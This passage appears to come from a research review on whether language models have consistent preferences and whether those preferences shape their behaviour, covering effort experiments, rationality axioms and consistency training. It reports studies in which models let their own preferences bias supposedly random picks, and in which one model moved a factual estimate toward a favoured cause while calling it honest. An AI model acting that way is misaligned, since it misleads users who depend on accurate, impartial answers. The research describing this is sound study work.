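A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the experiment, objected that the models may not have believed the offer. Ackerman replied that harmful rewards offered in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that their written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The reasoning is decent evidence, though the models didn't write any out in the main experiment. The harmful rewards are weaker evidence because they included funding for bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups,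 and developers may train a model to resist such projects whether or not the scenario is real. A model could therefore write a poor essay without believing that the sponsor would pay. Asking each model, in a copy of the conversation, how likely the sponsor is to pay would test the objection more directly.

A model could also believe the offer without treating it as a reason to write better. The request for effort is a direct instruction, whereas a reward works only if the model connects a better essay with a better chance of winning. The essay prompt also instructs the model to focus solely on the topic. In the three rankings of lives saved, even the low-ranked reward saves a person or an animal, and a conscientious writer might work equally hard for one life and for a thousand. But equal effort for any number of lives does not explain why the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better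 essays than a competition with no stated reward.

The harmful rewards also complicate Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion. These rewards were not part of the fitted rankings, but most of these models would probably have ranked them last. If so, an outcome's rank does affect the work at the very bottom of the scale. There is a hint of this in the main data, where the high-ranked side won 57.3 percent of the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps. Ackerman traces this to the policy ranking, where models seem to have written worse entries for the policies they ranked lowest. Models may put less effort into outcomes they reject without putting more into outcomes they favour.

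### Preferences that affect supposedly neutral answers

Preferences show up more clearly when a model can favour an outcome just by giving a different answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings predicted how often it picked each activity, with a correlation of 0.82. When the model had a clock it could have used as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the time would mean only after seeing it. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

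Most of the models the researchers tested had a similar bias, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what the models consider good for the friends. The models' own stated preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two kinds of rating were too closely related for the researchers to be sure.

In another of their tests, a user wanted an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had made a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised its figure from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

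A writer who wants to please the sponsor has to produce a better essay, which is harder than typing a different estimate. The bet also sets a good cause against a bad one, a starker contrast than most of Zhou and Ackerman's pairs. Either difference could explain why the estimates moved and the essays did not. Using Zhou and Ackerman's high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes in the bet would separate these explanations. If the giraffe estimates then shifted towards the high-ranked outcome, the fitted rankings would predict some behaviour outside the questionnaire, though not writing quality.

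Preferences may affect effort, though. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Stated principles and choices in context

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. These labels are hard to apply to language models, which express both in text. Slama and colleagues call answers to pairwise questions stated preferences, while Mazeika and colleagues treat similar answers as choices and fit utilities to them.

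Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, distinguish a model's stated preferences, which are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, from its revealed preferences, which are the patterns in its decisions about concrete, detailed situations. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Gu and colleagues found that the two diverge substantially. *Superficial Beliefs* also cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them.

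Some of the divergence may come from the scenarios. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, the blogger lydianottingham objects that Gu and colleagues cast the model as a person with a given appearance and income. In another prompt, Gu and colleagues make the model choose a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer and count the choice as gender bias. A model can play an assigned character or guess the more likely pronoun without abandoning a principle it stated earlier.

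*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight models give to a partner's payoff, to inequality and to the environment, once from standard one-shot questions and once from strategic games. Both estimates come from choices, so the comparison doesn't rely on stated principles. The one-shot answers suggested more concern for the partner and the environment than the games did. Every model's weight on the environment was high in its one-shot answers and substantially lower in its games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both. Weights fitted only to the one-shot answers would therefore have overstated how generously these models play the games.

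A user may also want a model's choices to change between settings. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user and estimated how much the models would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts rose when the user was on a business trip paid for by an employer and fell when the user was a student on a budget. An assistant that ranked rooms the same way for both travellers would be less useful to them, even though its choices would be more consistent.

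### What a failure of transfer counts against

Predicting essay quality from a ranking of outcomes requires further assumptions. Suppose the writer values winning the competition at u and losing at zero, and an entry of quality q wins with probability P(q) but takes effort c(q), measured on the same scale as u. A writer who maximises P(q)u − c(q) will write at least as well when u is larger. Asking for more effort improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations, which would not happen if c(q) were always zero, because the writer would already be doing its best. The models therefore do not seem to choose quality by weighing the reward in this way, unless they doubt the offer or the reward is worth very little compared with the effort.

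None of this contradicts a single ordering. The fitted ranking predicts which of two outcomes a model would pick, and the writing task doesn't offer that choice. A model would contradict its ranking if the sponsor let it choose what to fund and it picked the lower-ranked outcome. The null result also doesn't favour several orderings, because a mixture model fitted to the same answers wouldn't predict essay quality either. Testers would need a separate experiment to claim that writing tasks trigger another ordering, which ranks essays by quality and ignores the sponsor, because they could have invented a similar explanation for the opposite result.

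Fitted preferences also remain useful summaries of a model's judgements. They predict its choices between new pairs of options, its rankings in another format, the advice it gives users and, to some extent, its refusals.

The null result counts most against the view that fitted utilities are goals a model pursues whenever it can, which Mazeika and colleagues encourage by writing of value systems. In his post, Ackerman goes further, calling such preferences behaviourally inert and suggesting that those which look misaligned are probably not a safety concern. The donation advice is a strong reason to doubt this. Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked saving people from sub-Saharan Africa well above saving people from Western Europe. If a model carried this ranking into advice about where to send aid, it could affect who receives it, even if the model's essays were equally good for every sponsor.

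## Deciding whether to remove the inconsistency

When an assistant's preferences affect its advice, contradictions in those preferences can too. A user who asks about charities two at a time could be told that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A developer who finds such a cycle can change how the system asks the questions, have the model reason before it answers, train it to be consistent, or leave the cycle alone. The best option depends mostly on what causes the contradiction.

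### Matching the remedy to the cause

If position bias causes the inconsistency, asking each question in both listing orders and averaging the answers is usually enough to remove it. Liu and colleagues tried this with five models that ranked summaries by merge sort, which builds a ranking from pairwise comparisons and relies on transitivity to skip many of the pairs. Averaging brought every model's ranking closer to people's. The rank correlation rose from 0.277 to 0.312 for Mistral 7B, which gave the same answer in both orders for only 60 percent of pairs, and from 0.377 to 0.389 for Llama 3 8B, which was consistent for 76 percent. Averaging doubles the number of queries and doesn't change the model, so a user who asks only once still gets the biased answer.

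When the inconsistency comes from a factual error, the remedy is to give the model the facts. For example, if a model ranks Denver among the largest cities in some runs and among the smallest in others, the developer can put population figures in the prompt or let the model look them up. Training for consistency alone could make the error harder to find, because if the model always ranked Denver third, neither checking for cycles nor repeating the question would reveal the mistake. A model with few cycles can still be inaccurate. Mistral 7B had the second-fewest cycles of the five models, but its rankings of summaries were the furthest from people's.

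Neither averaging both listing orders nor supplying the relevant facts resolves a conflict of values. If an assistant still contradicts itself after the tester has done both, conflicting values become a more likely cause. The developer then has to decide which value should take priority, or whether any should.

### Reasoning before answering

Having a model reason before it answers is easy to try because it requires no new training. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning affects whether models satisfy the four axioms behind the classic expected utility theorem. They used models from several families and tested some of them both with and without reasoning. The models could answer A, B or "Indifferent".

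| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options in both listing orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | The choice changes with the order, or the model calls the options incomparable |
| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs a life, and staying silent, which also costs a life | The choices form a cycle |
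| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p percent chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | The model switches between the two more than once |
| Independence | Two options, such as $30 and $20, and then a 67 percent chance of each with $10 otherwise | The preference reverses |

Reasoning models complied more often across families and sizes. The paper shows the compliance rates in charts and doesn't list them.

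Better arithmetic probably explains part of the improvement. The questions on continuity and independence instruct the model to maximise its monetary gain, so they have correct answers. In the continuity example, the gamble is worth more than $20 on average whenever p is above 50, and a model that works this out will switch exactly once. Even without that instruction, the reasoning models tended to choose whatever paid more on average. Many of the models without reasoning barely responded to differences in average payoff.

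But arithmetic does not fully explain why Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect. One of their tasks, putting events in chronological order, also has correct answers, yet reasoning increased cycles on it for all ten models. For DeepSeek-V2's chat model, the share of five-event sets without a cycle fell from 93.8 to 81.6 percent. These older models reasoned because the prompt told them to, whereas developers now train many models to reason before answering. That training may account for the difference, so adding "think step by step" to a prompt may not have the same effect.

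Reasoning also left some contradictions. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen 3 4B for the lowest price at which it would sell items such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. With reasoning on, it would sell for an average of $5.17 and pay an average of $7.89. A trader could buy an item from the model and sell it back for an average profit of $2.72. The researchers suggest that, when selling, the model gives what it considers a fair price instead of one based on its own valuation.

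A model's written reasoning is not always a good guide to its answer either. When Qwen 3 8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it concluded in its reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI cannot receive money, but then it answered "B", the $30.

### Penalising contradictions during training

Andrews proposes using the tests themselves as a training signal. For budget choices, a developer would score a batch of questions as follows:

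1. Give the model one role, such as a household shopper, and keep it for the whole batch.
2. Generate budgets with random prices, and describe each one in several different wordings.
3. Record what the model buys in every round.
4. Compute Afriat's efficiency index e for the whole batch. The penalty is 1 − e.

Training could minimise the ordinary training loss plus w(1 − e), where e is the index, 1 − e is the penalty for inconsistency, and w sets how much consistency matters. The earlier example with meat and tomatoes had an index of 0.80, so its penalty would be 0.20. For probability forecasts, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which would be 0.05 for the contradictory rain forecasts in the earlier example.

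No one has to label the right answers, because the prices determine which purchases contradict each other. Andrews also suggests that a second model could write new problems based on the contradictions found so far. Different wordings of one problem count as the same problem, so the penalty also discourages sensitivity to phrasing. Afriat's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so if a model's answers satisfy it, one utility function can explain them all.

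The proposal does not include a training experiment, but Andrews cites several studies in which training made probability forecasts more coherent. In one, by Chandak and colleagues, the training rewarded accurate forecasts without targeting coherence, which suggests that fixing errors can also remove contradictions.

The efficiency index may be a weak signal for training because it depends only on the worst cycle in the batch. Suppose one cycle lowers the index to 0.80 and ten others would each lower it only to 0.95. Removing all ten milder cycles would leave the index at 0.80 and the penalty at 0.20. The model could also reduce the penalty to zero by following a fixed rule, such as spending half its budget on each good. Aguiar and Kashaev add that the penalty could interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways, and that someone has to choose its weight.

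Andrews acknowledges that the choice of axioms matters too. A stricter penalty, based on expected utility, would also discourage ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball and let them choose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most models nearly always chose the first urn. That choice alone breaks no axiom, since a chooser may expect fewer red balls in the second urn. But if the chooser also prefers the first urn when black wins, no single set of probabilities explains both choices. Some people consider this caution sensible for a system that faces uncertainty, and a developer who agrees would have to use weaker axioms.

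### Training on consistent examples

A developer can instead remove contradictions from the training data. In the repair experiment mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues randomly reversed 10 percent of the comparisons people had made between summaries, to simulate noise. They then ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and rebuilt the data from that ranking. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on the noisy data, on the repaired data, and on repaired data that also included questions about which summary was worse. The table gives the results in percent.

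| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in both listing orders | "Better" and "worse" answers agree | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 | 70.3 |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| Repaired, with "worse" questions | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 69.7 |

Most of the reduction in cycles came from training on comparisons at all, even noisy ones. The repair reduced them further, but it also increased the data from 14,800 to 30,900 comparisons, so the extra examples may explain part of this further reduction. Becoming more transitive did not make the model answer questions about "better" and "worse" consistently. It learned to do so only when the training data included both kinds of question.

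The repair suits random errors, because there is a correct label to restore. But it would also treat a real minority opinion as an error. If six raters prefer one summary and four prefer the other, the repaired data contain only the majority's answer.

Aguiar and Kashaev tuned a forecasting model on consistent data they generated from scratch, which improved its predictions of people's purchases. For each simulated consumer, a program repeatedly divided the budget at random among three goods and kept each purchase only if the consumer's whole record still satisfied the generalised axiom. When forecasting ten rounds ahead, the tuned model did better than the original for 121 of the 154 real consumers and worse for 33.

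The researchers did not tune another copy on purchases generated without the consistency check, so it is uncertain whether the data's consistency caused the improvement. The model also predicted other people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that similar training would make an assistant's own choices consistent.

### What a single ordering offers

A system that follows one ordering is safe from traders who would charge it for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start. An agent that negotiates contracts needs this protection far more than one that compares jokes. A developer could instead leave the preferences alone and block the trades, for example by giving the agent a record of past deals and forbidding it to pay for something it has already given up. But such rules cover only the schemes the developer foresees, so consistent preferences are the better protection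 for an agent that handles money.

An ordering also makes a system easier to predict. With 50 options, merge sort can find the ordering in at most 237 comparisons, and the ordering then predicts the choice in all 1,225 pairs. Aguiar and Kashaev found a correlation of 0.46 between a consumer's efficiency index and the accuracy of the tuned model's forecasts. Liu and colleagues found that models with fewer cycles more often repeated their answers when asked again, although this is partly because random variation produces cycles.

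But choices can be predictable without following an ordering. The assistant in the running example gives the same four answers every time, so anyone who has seen them can predict the next one. An ordering that changes with the prompt is also of little use for prediction. When Tak and colleagues instructed Qwen 3 4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs, yet such emotional instructions only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms. A developer who wants predictable behaviour therefore has to test whether each prompt produces an ordering and whether that ordering stays the same across prompts.

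### Consistent pursuit of a bad aim

An assistant that always prefers the most harmful available reply has a consistent ordering. Making a system with bad aims more consistent could make it more dangerous, since an agent with contradictory preferences may undo its own work. Andrews intends the penalties to supplement other training signals. A bad aim is easier to discover when one ranking summarises it, but this helps only if someone looks at the ranking, tests the options where the aim does harm, and can still correct the aim.

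The penalty also doesn't show which of several contradictory answers is the mistake. In the running example, reversing any one of the three pairwise answers breaks the cycle:

- Reversing a over b gives the ordering b, c, a.
- Reversing b over c gives c, a, b.
- Reversing c over a gives a, b, c.

All three orderings are equally consistent. The assistant already picks c from the full menu, which fits the ordering c, a, b, so training that makes the smallest correction would probably produce that ordering. But if the assistant's choices come from a shortlist with transitive criteria, its deciding criterion ranks the replies b, c, a, and the smallest correction would reverse its ranking of b above c. A developer who knows which answer is wrong can train on that answer directly. Otherwise, the developer should find out before applying the penalty, because the penalty will remove the contradiction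 they would need to investigate.

### Users who disagree

When contradictions come from different users' views, a single ordering has to favour some users over others. Suppose again that three equal groups rank the replies a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The table shows how many of the three pairwise answers each group would agree with.

| Assistant's answers | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
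| The ordering a, b, c | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The majority's cycle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each group's own ordering | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The cycle treats the groups equally and matches more of their preferences in total than any single ordering without ties. Removing it would give one group every answer it prefers and the other two groups only one each. The cycle may be a reasonable compromise for an assistant that answers isolated questions from the public. The compromise fails when all three replies are available, because whichever one the assistant chooses, a majority prefers another.

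The best reply to this objection is in the last row. An assistant can be consistent with each user and still give different users different answers. Andrews's penalty allows this because it applies only to inconsistency within an assigned role. If the role describes the user's priorities, the assistant can learn a separate ordering for each set of priorities without being penalized. The penalty would discourage switching between orderings while the role stays the same.

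This solution requires the assistant to know what the user values, and a wrong guess would give the user a consistent ranking based on someone else's values. The assistant could ask the user when the answer matters. Asking doesn't help when a decision applies to everyone, such as which posts a website removes. The operator then has to adopt one policy, and consistency matters more because people expect the same rule to cover similar posts. The operator can still choose that policy openly instead of leaving the disagreement to be resolved in training.

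The objection also applies only to contradictions that reflect real disagreement. No group of users is worse off, for example, if a model stops contradicting itself about the population of Denver.

### Options that may be incomparable

Wang raises a different objection, that some options have no correct ranking even for one person with all the facts. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The options were not equally good, because making his contribution to the war slightly more valuable would not have settled the choice. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise such a case. A weighted sum always produces a winner or a tie. Pareto dominance can leave options unranked, but it does so even for some easy choices, such as the choice between preventing the Holocaust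 and having a piece of cake, if cake counts as a separate objective.

An agent that could recognise a hard choice would still have to resolve it. According to Wang, people can often form a preference by deliberating, even without learning new facts. An AI agent would have to revise its own objectives to do the same, and it is unclear whether developers should allow that.

Training a model to score well on a consistency test can make its answers less accurate. Tak and colleagues count an answer of "incomparable" as a violation of completeness, along with choices that change when the options are listed in a different order. Changing a choice because of the order is a defect, but "incomparable" may be the most accurate answer available, and training on this test would teach the model to stop giving it.

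Wang notes that a minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. If they are right, a complete ranking exists, but an assistant that confidently presents its own ranking still hides how little it knows.

A more practical reply is that systems often have to act. A self-driving car can't stop in traffic just because two paths are incomparable. But an agent can pick an option without claiming that it is better. Wang considers an arbitrary pick entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but often inappropriate for a choice like the student's. An assistant could book either city and tell the user that it had no strong reason for its pick, but leave the weightier decision to the person it affects. Wang argues, however, that referring decisions to people is insufficient in many settings.

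As an alternative, Wang explores using an ensemble. In one possible version, several scoring rules with different weights would rank the options separately, and the system would report a hard choice when the rules disagree and would still disagree after a small improvement to one option. The developer could still insist on consistency wherever the rules agree. In the earlier example, reply g+ is both safer and more helpful than g, while h is safer but less helpful than either. Training could penalise the assistant for picking g over g+ without penalising it for answering that neither g nor h is better.
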